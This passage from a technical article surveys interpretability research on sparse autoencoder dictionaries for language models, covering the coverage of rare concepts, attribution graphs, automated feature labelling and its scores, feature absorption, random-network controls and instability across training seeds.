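Suppose that a model is trained on 10 trillion tokens and that the same rule applies to it. (The training figure is invented.)

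| The concept comes up once in | Mentions during the model's training | Live features needed for an even chance of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 10 million | About 1 million |
| 12 million tokens | 830,000 | About 12 million |
| 1 billion tokens | 10,000 | About 1 billion |

The model could well learn about a village or a rare disease from ten thousand mentions. But to have an even chance of including that concept, a dictionary would need a billion live features, about 83 times as many as the largest Sonnet dictionary has. If each feature needs a fixed number of examples, the dictionary would also need 83 times as much training data. Training compute grows with the number of features times the amount of data, so it would rise by a factor of almost 7,000.

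A dictionary can miss most rare concepts and still describe ordinary text fairly well. Suppose that a model has a billion concepts and that the *n*th most common one comes up 1/*n* times as often as the most common, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Suppose also that a dictionary has entries for exactly the 12 million most common. It then contains only 1.2% of the concepts. To find its share of all mentions, we can use the fact that 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N* is roughly ln *N* + 0.58:

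(ln 12,000,000 + 0.58) / (ln 1,000,000,000 + 0.58) ≈ 16.9 / 21.3 ≈ 79%.

So coverage could be 1.2% or 79%, depending on whether one counts concepts or mentions. The lower figure matters more for finding out whether a model has a particular piece of rare and dangerous knowledge.

Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding all of Sonnet's features, even in the one layer they studied. They estimated that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than it took to train Sonnet.

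### What happens when the reconstruction replaces the activations

Another way to measure what a dictionary loses needs no list of concepts. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. They report this as perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would make the next token as hard to guess. When Cunningham and colleagues did this in one layer of Pythia-70M, perplexity rose from 25 to 40.

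Many studies report instead how much of the model's performance the reconstruction preserves, compared with setting the activations to zero:

share recovered = (L<sub>zero</sub> − L<sub>reconstruction</sub>) / (L<sub>zero</sub> − L<sub>original</sub>).

Each L is the model's prediction error, or loss. By this measure, OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 scores 98.2%. But setting the whole residual stream to zero damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 12.0 when the stream is set to zero, and is 2.18 with the reconstruction. The score is then (12.0 − 2.18) / (12.0 − 2.0) = 98.2%, even though a model may need a great deal of extra training to reduce its loss from 2.18 to 2.0.

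The OpenAI group therefore preferred to express the drop in performance in terms of pretraining compute. When the dictionary's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This measure makes the dictionary look much worse, but it is probably more useful. The group also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active features.

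### What the remainder contains

Some of the unexplained remainder consists of concepts too rare to have a feature, and some comes from the method. Templeton and colleagues believe that the L1 penalty significantly harmed their dictionaries by shrinking feature activations. They also suspect that models spread some features over several layers. An autoencoder trained on the middle of the model cannot properly capture a feature that later layers help to compute.

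OpenAI's results suggest that more entries alone would not remove the rest. The group trained TopK autoencoders of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to the share of variance they failed to explain. One part of the formula shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the other depends only on *k*, the number of features active at once:

exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*).

For *k* = 32 this is about 0.20, and for *k* = 128 it is about 0.18. Within the range the group tested, roughly a fifth of the variance seems to stay unexplained however many entries one adds. The formula must fail eventually, because a dictionary with an entry for every possible activation would reconstruct everything. Shrinkage cannot explain the missing variance, since these were TopK autoencoders. The group suggested that the activations may contain noise or structure that a short sum of directions does not capture. A dictionary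 loses nothing by omitting noise, but the fit cannot show whether the missing variance is noise or structure.

### Circuits return as attribution graphs

Once researchers had dictionaries for language models, they could trace circuits between learned features instead of between polysemantic neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this for an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

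Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and usually a block of neurons called an MLP. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features can replace the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

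Their replacement model is the original model with the transcoder's features in place of all its MLPs. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original about 50% of the time. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

That is not accurate enough to explain a particular answer, so the group builds a corrected version for each prompt:

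1. Run the original model on the prompt and record where each attention head gathers information from.
2. Replace the MLPs with transcoder features, but keep the recorded attention patterns and scaling factors fixed.
3. Add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original MLP's output, to supply exactly the missing amount.
4. Draw a graph with an arrow from each active feature, input token and error node to whatever it affects.
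5. Remove the nodes and arrows that contribute little to the answer.

The strength of an arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* is a<sub>s</sub>w<sub>s→t</sub>, the activation of *s* times the weight between them. The strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Cammarata's group had broken down the input to a single curve detector in the same way. In a made-up example, a "basketball" feature might receive 3 × 2 = 6 from a "Michael Jordan" feature, 1 × 1 = 1 from a "sport" feature and 3 from error nodes, for a total of 10. The 3 from error nodes would mean that 30% of the feature's input is unexplained.

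The corrected model always gives the original's answer, but only because the error nodes guarantee it. Nothing in the graph explains an error node, so any path traced back to one stops there. In one of the group's example graphs, features and tokens supplied 80% of the input to the nodes that mattered, but only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced all the way back to words in the prompt. Small gaps compound with each step. If errors supply a fifth of the input at every step, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the influence can still be traced after two steps.

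The graphs can still show how a model reaches an answer. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum, while another computes from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit is 5. To test this, the group suppressed the features for a number ending in 6. Haiku then output 98, which keeps the tens digit of 95 and has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku output 91. The group therefore warned against reading too much into the exact numbers.

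Other graphs explain almost nothing. When the group gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, it refused, but the group could not trace why because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Those error nodes evidently contained something important. Unusual inputs like this are also the ones a safety auditor would most want explained.

Because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they also leave out how those patterns formed. When asked what year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that features for the letter B led to the answer, but not how Haiku had recognised 1945 as correct, because that depended on where the attention heads gathered information. A larger dictionary of the same kind would not fix this. By default, the graphs omit inactive features too, even though Haiku may answer a question only because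 a "can't answer" feature was suppressed.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method for case studies of Haiku's behaviour, including how it plans ahead and why it sometimes makes things up. They reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the published cases are presumably among the successes. But it is one of the most informative numbers in this literature because it reflects how well the whole procedure works, not just the dictionary.

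### Dictionaries and other inventories in 2026

Researchers continue to use and modify these methods. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 includes sparse autoencoders and transcoders for its openly available Gemma 3 models, so others can study the models without training these tools themselves. A post in Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* reported that a feature's connections to later parts of a model help predict whether the feature will steer the model's behaviour. The June 2026 *Circuits Updates* described autoencoders that average over whole turns of a conversation.

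Gurnee and others at Anthropic took a different approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Instead of learning a dictionary, they calculated one direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the residual stream affects its final state at the same and later tokens, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. The result is a table of numbers J. For an activation h, the method scores all tokens by

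softmax(W<sub>U</sub> norm(J h)),

where W<sub>U</sub> is the model's own table for turning its final state into a score for each token, "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. For example, when the group told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" came out on top in several layers.

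At most about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. This would be a very poor dictionary by the usual measure of reconstruction, though it captures something important. The group asked Sonnet to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before Sonnet answered, they replaced part of its representation of that item with the corresponding part for another item, swapping either what the token directions could express or the rest.

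| Part swapped | New item among the five most likely answers |
|---|---|
| The part that token directions express (6 to 7% of the variance) | 59% |
| The rest (about 93% of the variance) | 5% |

A small share of the variance can therefore have most of the effect on what a model reports. This makes the 65% figure for Sonnet's dictionaries harder to interpret, because the 35% they leave out could matter a great deal or hardly at all. However, the experiment concerns only verbal reports. With these directions suppressed, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, though it struggled with more complex reasoning.

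The token directions come with names, so nobody has to label them. But the names are again limited to a fixed list, this time the model's vocabulary. In its basic form, the method has no direction for a concept that takes more than one token, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, though the group describes extensions for longer words and phrases.

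## Who names the features: human concepts in labels and scores

A sparse autoencoder's features start out with only a number, unlike the token directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A person or a language model has to describe each feature in words before anyone can look it up by name, and researchers often test these descriptions against concepts that people have already named. Human concepts can therefore still limit a dictionary learned without a list of concepts, during both labeling and scoring.

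Using human concepts to label features after they are learned does less damage than starting from a fixed list of concepts. If a dictionary feature for vertical rails were labeled "cradle", its direction and examples would be unchanged. Someone could correct the label later, though a search for "rails" would miss the feature until then.

### From fixed words to free sentences

Researchers began to replace Broden's fixed words before they had large dictionaries to label. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, took about 20,000 neurons from seven image networks and showed three people the picture regions that most excited each one. The 60,000 answers to the question of what the regions had in common became training data for a captioning model. Their method, MILAN, uses this model to propose descriptions *d* for a new neuron's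 regions *E*, and picks the one with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d).

The first term is high if a person would probably describe these regions that way. The second raises the score of descriptions that people seldom give for other neurons. Suppose a neuron responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. The model might give "animals" a probability of 15% for these regions and 5% for neurons in general, and "grass near animals" probabilities of 10% and 0.1%. With natural logarithms, "animals" scores −1.30 and "grass near animals" scores −0.92, so MILAN chooses the more specific description.

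MILAN's descriptions were closer to people's than Network Dissection's labels in all four networks compared. MILAN described one neuron as responding to splashes of water, for which Network Dissection had no clear equivalent. But MILAN also called brass instruments noodle dishes, and missed the cupcakes in a neuron for dog faces and cupcakes. MILAN has no list of permitted labels, but it learned to describe neurons from a fixed set of human answers. *CoSy* (2024) notes that this limits MILAN's use on other tasks.

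*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to compare pictures with words, which avoids the need to collect descriptions. Given unlabelled pictures and a list of words, the method picks the word whose CLIP scores across the pictures most closely follow the neuron's activations. The user still has to supply the list, though it can be very long and is easy to change.

### Language models as labellers

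In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the labels. They gave GPT-4 pieces of text with a GPT-2 neuron's activation at each token, and it wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. According to OpenAI's announcement, the group published labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly, and just over 1,000, about a third of 1%, scored at least 0.8. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than those people wrote.

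Researchers soon used the same approach for dictionary features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 text snippets for each feature it had to label. EleutherAI, the research group where several of them worked, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

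The label depends on which snippets the labelling model is given. For one feature, the strongest examples led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range of activation led to a broader label that also included "buff" and the television character Buffy. The broader label predicted when the feature is active with 93% accuracy, compared with 74% for the first. For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest examples gave a good label, with 89% accuracy, but examples from the whole range gave a vague one about prepositions and articles, which did little better than guessing. The study of curve detectors had shown why researchers should look at the whole range, but a labelling model can fail to find the pattern in more varied examples.

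A neuron's label can also depend on the instructions given to the model that writes it. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label the same neuron using differently worded prompts. One label was about successful achievement, another about conversational idioms, and a third about verbs followed by adverbs or prepositions.

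### How a label gets its score

Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation. A language model is given only the label and a text, and predicts the activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, which is 1 for a perfect match up to scale and 0 for no linear relation. Suppose a feature responds to rivers, lakes and banks of any kind, and its label is "bodies of water".

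| Token | The | river | bank | was | muddy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from the label | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.875, although the label misses "bank" entirely, because the prediction is right about the strongest activation and the three zeros.

Simulation is expensive, so Paulo and colleagues introduced cheaper tests. In detection, the scoring model only has to decide whether the feature is active anywhere in a text. For the same label, the results might be:

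| Text | Feature active | Guess from the label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The river was muddy | Yes | Yes | Right |
| They swam in the lake | Yes | Yes | Right |
| She owes the bank money | Yes | No | Wrong |
| The sea was calm | No | Yes | Wrong |
| He plays the piano | No | No | Right |
| The train left at noon | No | No | Right |

The guesses are right for two thirds of the active texts and two thirds of the inactive ones, so the score is 0.67. Random guessing would score 0.5. A related test, fuzzing, marks some tokens in each text and scores guesses about whether the label fits them.

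For a dictionary trained on Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues' labels had a median score of about 0.75 in both tests, while randomly assigned labels scored 0.51. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports almost the same medians for another dictionary, and higher scores for more specific features. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 labels. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores, so the automated tests roughly agree with human judgement.

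A label that scores 0.75 can still be wrong about most of the texts it picks out, because most features are active in fewer than one text in a thousand. If 1,000 texts in a million activate a feature, a label that correctly classifies 75% of the active texts and 75% of the inactive ones will pick out 750 active texts and 249,750 inactive ones. The score doesn't reflect this because the test uses equal numbers of active and inactive texts.

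### What else affects the scores

A scoring model may also be able to do well without a good label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website. Most of the active snippets had their strongest activation on the middle token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, ignoring the label and text, scored 0.979, while the language models taking the test scored 0.838. The site had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. Under less favourable assumptions about their positions, the rule still scored 0.880.

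The language models seldom followed this rule in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer, so their scores may not be inflated. But a high score on this test doesn't prove that a model used the label. To remove the clue, Chen cut snippets at random places and ran a simulation test on 49 features. A commercial model achieved a correlation of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The labels therefore carry information about the features, but leave most of the variation in activation unexplained.

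van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how stable the scores are. Rewording a label had little effect on simulation and detection scores. Drawing a new random sample of texts had a large effect, and the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores stayed fairly steady, which hid the problem. Choices such as the texts and the labelling model also affected scores more than the type of autoencoder did. A small difference between the scores of two published dictionaries is therefore weak evidence that one is easier to interpret.

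### One neuron with three meanings

Changing the texts used to study a neuron can change its apparent meaning. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the ten sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, a Google language model from 2018. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

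Any one of these collections would have suggested a clear label. Two annotators looked at sets of top sentences for 25 neurons and agreed that 80% of the sets had a pattern, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections. Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons, with patterns in 82% of sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each collection occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and similar, even if the direction has no single meaning. Some directions did behave consistently across collections, so the group recommends testing a label on several collections before accepting it.

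Dictionary features may be less prone to the illusion because each is inactive on most text, but their labels are open to the same doubt. Van der Ben and colleagues found that a feature's scores agreed poorly even between two general collections of text, where a difference in subject matter is unlikely to be the reason. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied a stricter test to neuron labels written by GPT-4: a neuron should respond to every text that mentions the concept and to no others. Even the labels given with the most confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little causal effect on how the model used the concept.

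### A feature that is silent on "short"

A label can also fit every example that activates a feature and still be wrong about texts that don't activate it. This happens in absorption, as with the "Asia" feature that does not respond to India. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the problem and looked for it in real feature dictionaries, using the first letters of words.

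In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 responds to most words that start with S, but not to "short". Feature 1085 responds to "short" and its variants. Its direction contains a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as that of feature 6510, but it activates about five times as strongly on this word, so it adds a similar amount. Switching off feature 1085 made the model much less likely to give S as the first letter of "short". After the "starts with S" component was removed from the feature's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore still used the information that "short" starts with S, but a reader who trusted the label of feature 6510 would look for it in the wrong place.

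Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds that others had published. Larger and sparser dictionaries had more of it. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature clearly activates in its place.

Label scores mostly miss absorption because the inactive texts in the tests are sampled at random. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions India. A test with 100 inactive texts then has about a 90% chance of including no mention of India, so the label "Asia" can get a perfect score. *C²R* (2026) reports that its training method, which is meant to reduce absorption, made no significant difference to the automated label score, as expected if the score is barely sensitive to absorption.

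Comparing features side by side can reveal problems with their labels. For *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three experts inspected features from a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. One of them compared two features whose labels each looked accurate alone, and noticed that the feature for words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", apparently did not respond to "state", which had its own feature.

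Chanin and colleagues could count the missed words because people already know which words start with S. Their test, like those with London boroughs and annotated pictures, relies on a human-made list to determine when a feature should have been active.

### A feature that no language has a word for

Suppose a language model has learned to detect a property of arguments that no language has a word for. The property occurs in court rulings, football forums and recipes. It depends on the order of the claims and how confident each one sounds, and it helps the model predict that the writer is about to change position. An autoencoder could learn a feature for this property because it trains only on activations. A labelling model would be given 40 snippets with little obvious in common.

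The labeling model might label the feature "hedging language". If 70% of the active texts contain hedges and only 20% of the inactive ones do, the label correctly classifies 70% of the active texts and 80% of the inactive ones. Its detection score is 0.75, the usual median, so nobody would have a reason to recheck it. The model might instead write "various unrelated texts", which would score 0.5, and a researcher would dismiss the feature as noise.

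Each expert in the DECODE study made fewer than 170 judgements, and a classifier extended these to the rest of the 16,384 features. By this estimate, 43 to 46% of the features had no coherent pattern and 45 to 51% were well explained. These figures are rough because the judgements were few and the classifier was not very reliable. Automated scores would not have been a good substitute for the experts. On 233 features that one of the researchers labelled separately, a rule based on scores alone accepted 58% of the patternless features as well explained. But people also have trouble telling a feature without a pattern from one whose pattern they do not recognise. One expert found few matches for the label "missing" until noticing that phrases such as "citation omitted" fitted it.

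Some features that look like noise have a simple effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found no simple pattern in the texts that activate one such feature, but activating it made the model write words related to reputation. Labeling a feature by its effect can therefore work when labeling it by its inputs fails.

A feature that English has no word for can often be described in a sentence, as high-low frequency detectors can. Features that no short description fits are harder, and OpenAI acknowledged that some neurons might be like this. One could invent a name for such a feature and explain it by examples, much as Hewitt and colleagues proposed for the sentiment neuron. One could also leave out the label and test whether people can use the examples to sort new texts, as Borowski and colleagues did with pictures. Success would show that the feature has a pattern people can learn,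 even if they can't put it into words, but failure wouldn't rule one out.

### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia is the closest equivalent to OpenAI Microscope for language models. Johnny Lin created it in the summer of 2023 as a reference for GPT-2's neurons. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025), Lin says the site began partly as a game in which players wrote labels. They submitted more than 10,000, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 the site dropped the game to focus on tools for researchers.

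By late 2026, Neuronpedia let visitors search 50 million features and other directions from models such as Gemma, Qwen and Llama. Each has its own page and link, as on Microscope. The page shows the texts that activate the feature most and the tokens it makes the model more likely to produce. Visitors can also enter their own text to see whether the feature responds, which was not possible on Microscope because its collection of pictures was fixed.

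Unlike Microscope, Neuronpedia labels its features. Language models write the labels, which Neuronpedia's makers admitted in *Announcing Neuronpedia* were "not currently amazing". Seeing a label first may also make a reader judge the examples less independently. The DECODE researchers saw signs of this in the one expert who read summaries of the labels before the examples. But a catalogue of this size would be hard to use without labels, and visitors can also find features without relying on them, by running a text through a model and seeing which features respond most. For example, entering a sentence about railings can turn up a feature for rails that is labelled "cradle".

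### Searching with imperfect labels

Having people check every label would be expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) budgets about $2.20 to test one label for an image neuron, with three people judging 180 inputs and an expected error of 20 to 25% in the resulting score. At that price, checking one label for each of the roughly 12 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost about $26 million.

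The best defence of labels that take little effort to produce is that they only need to help a researcher choose which neurons to examine. Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN's descriptions to find neurons that respond to faces in networks trained on pictures with blurred faces. They also searched for neurons that respond to written text in a classifier that had learned to rely on such text. Deleting those neurons made the classifier more robust, which is evidence for the labels that does not depend on their scores.

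This defence works better for finding a feature than for showing that a model lacks one. If an auditor searches for "deception" and 15 of the 20 results are wrong, the auditor loses some time testing them. But if the relevant feature is labelled "dialogue in plays", the search will not return it, and the auditor will have no sign that anything is missing.

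## Whether a learned dictionary describes the model or the method

A dictionary feature with an accurate label may still be weak evidence about the model. An autoencoder can learn a feature for the word "river" from any activations that distinguish "river" from other words, and even an untrained network can produce such activations. The features also depend partly on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Researchers can check for the first problem by building a dictionary for a network with random weights, and for the second by retraining the autoencoder on the same network from different starting weights and comparing the results.

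### Controls from before dictionaries

The 2017 work already included tests of this kind. Bau's group rotated AlexNet's activations to check whether an arbitrary set of axes would match as many concepts as the neurons did. Kim's group retrained each concept activation vector many times and discarded concepts with unstable scores. Neither test used an untrained network. Julius Adebayo, Been Kim and others introduced that control for saliency maps in 2018, by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. If a map looks the same afterwards, it can't be showing what the network has learned.

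### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this control to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each.

| Version | Weights | Vectors for the input tokens |
|---|---|---|
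| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Fully randomized | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned ones | Random, but the same each time a token appears |
| Partly randomized | Random, as above | Learned |
| Untrained | As they were before training began | As they were before training began |
| Noise control | Learned | A new random vector every time, even for a repeated token |

The group trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens, sampled 100 features from each dictionary, and used Llama 3.1 70B to write labels and complete the fuzzing test. For the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. A good average label score is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything.

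Part of the explanation may be that text is already sparse, because any passage contains only a few of the many possible words and topics. A random layer can preserve this structure. In the earlier two-neuron example, cats, cars and lamps had the directions (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8) and (−1, 0). Suppose an untrained layer turns the activations (*a*, *b*) into (*a* + 2*b*, *b*). The three directions become (2.2, 0.8), (−1, −0.8) and (−1, 0). They are still different, so an autoencoder could find a feature for each. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small simulations that random networks make their input look even sparser, but left open which effect matters more.

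The group also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, as a rough measure of abstractness. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In randomized models it stayed low, so most features responded to one or a few tokens. The label scores did not show this difference between trained and randomized models.

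Two other results limit the conclusion. *Towards Monosemanticity* compared its one-layer transformer with a random one, and the label scores distinguished the two. Heap and colleagues likewise found a larger gap between trained and random models when the models were small. Adam Karvonen and others found that autoencoders extracted much more structure from a trained chess-playing model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from text because useful chess concepts, such as the knight fork, need not be rare.

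### Dictionaries with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the network. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B, but prevented parts of each autoencoder from learning freely. The figures below are for JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a separate threshold for each feature, with about 160 features active at once.

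| Autoencoder | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 |
| Decoder directions stay close to their random start | 0.79 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.58 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.60 |

In another type of autoencoder, features kept close to their random starting values had an average label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for fully trained features. The differences on standard probing and editing benchmarks were also small.

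However, "close" was a loose requirement. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that started at right angles to one of the network's real features could reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, so this autoencoder could still learn a good deal. The fixed versions reconstructed the activations much worse, and with a fixed encoder only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7. The experiment is good evidence that the usual scores are too easy to achieve. Korznikov and colleagues claim only this, and they say explicitly that they are not rejecting autoencoders.

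Their other experiment is harder to dismiss. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time and some far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, which fits the shortage of rare concepts in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

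### Training the same autoencoder again

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

Dictionary features have no natural order, so comparing two dictionaries requires a way to pair them up. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose dictionaries A and B have three features each, with these cosine similarities:

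| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

Pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B3 and A3 with B2 gives a total of 2.40. Pairing features with the same number gives 2.25, so the algorithm chooses the first arrangement. With a cut-off of 0.7, A1 and A3 have counterparts, but A2 does not, although B2 is very similar to it. Matching every feature to its nearest neighbour would give all three a counterpart. In real dictionaries, the choice between these rules made almost no difference.

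Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if comparing encoder weights and comparing decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they trained nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

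The unshared features had lower label scores on average, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The feature paired with it in the second dictionary responded to something quite different. The second dictionary had no separate feature for these abbreviations, although the information might have been spread over other features.

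Earlier studies had found more agreement between dictionaries trained from different seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for example, reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose suggest that this is because such studies used smaller dictionaries and ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, which are more stable than TopK autoencoders. They also learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the first Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so similarities between those dictionaries may come partly from that shared seed.

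### What changes from run to run

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 features. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other dictionaries contained a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable.

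Removing unstable features had a smaller effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were removed. A second training run therefore mostly reproduces the features with the largest effects. It is less likely to reproduce rare features, because unstable features also tended to be active less often. The labels of unstable features were more often about spelling, and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features.

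Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but those from different runs occupied much the same part of the activation space. The runs may have described the same space using different sets of directions. To test whether this could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 80 independent features and 20 more that all lay in one plane. The 80 independent features reappeared in almost every run, while the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and seldom matched the true directions. A shared plane is therefore enough to make features unstable, though the group acknowledges that real features may be unstable for other reasons.

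Models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways to describe such a shape, either by a few directions that together span it or by a set of points along it. Both descriptions can be accurate, but they lead to different dictionary entries.

Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the random-network control. With a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the labels could still score well. Retraining therefore showed a difference between the trained and random networks that label scores alone would not have shown.

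### Whether more data would help

In the GPT-2 experiment, training the autoencoders for longer removed only some of the differences between the dictionaries. The share of unstable features fell with training on up to 10 billion tokens, but it levelled off at about 8%.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction came close to the reference with far less data. With 5 million tokens, however, only 2% of features closely matched those in the reference, and with 50 million it was 29%. The same group proved that a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of the data will converge on the same features as one trained on all of it if four conditions hold:

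1. Both autoencoders have the same design and training objective.
2. Both samples of activations represent the same overall distribution.
3. Training gets close to the best possible solution as the amount of data grows.
4. There is only one best solution, apart from the order of the features.

More data helps with the second condition but not the fourth, because if two dictionaries describe the activations equally well, more of the same activations will not show which is right. Paulo and Belrose instead attribute the problem to the third condition, because the training objective has many local optima, solutions that no small adjustment can improve. The plateau at 8% fits either explanation. The difference matters because a better training procedure could fix the third problem but not the fourth.

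### Larger dictionaries change the entries

The choice of dictionary size raises a similar problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether dictionaries approach a canonical list as they grow. They called a list canonical if it is unique and complete and its entries cannot be divided further.

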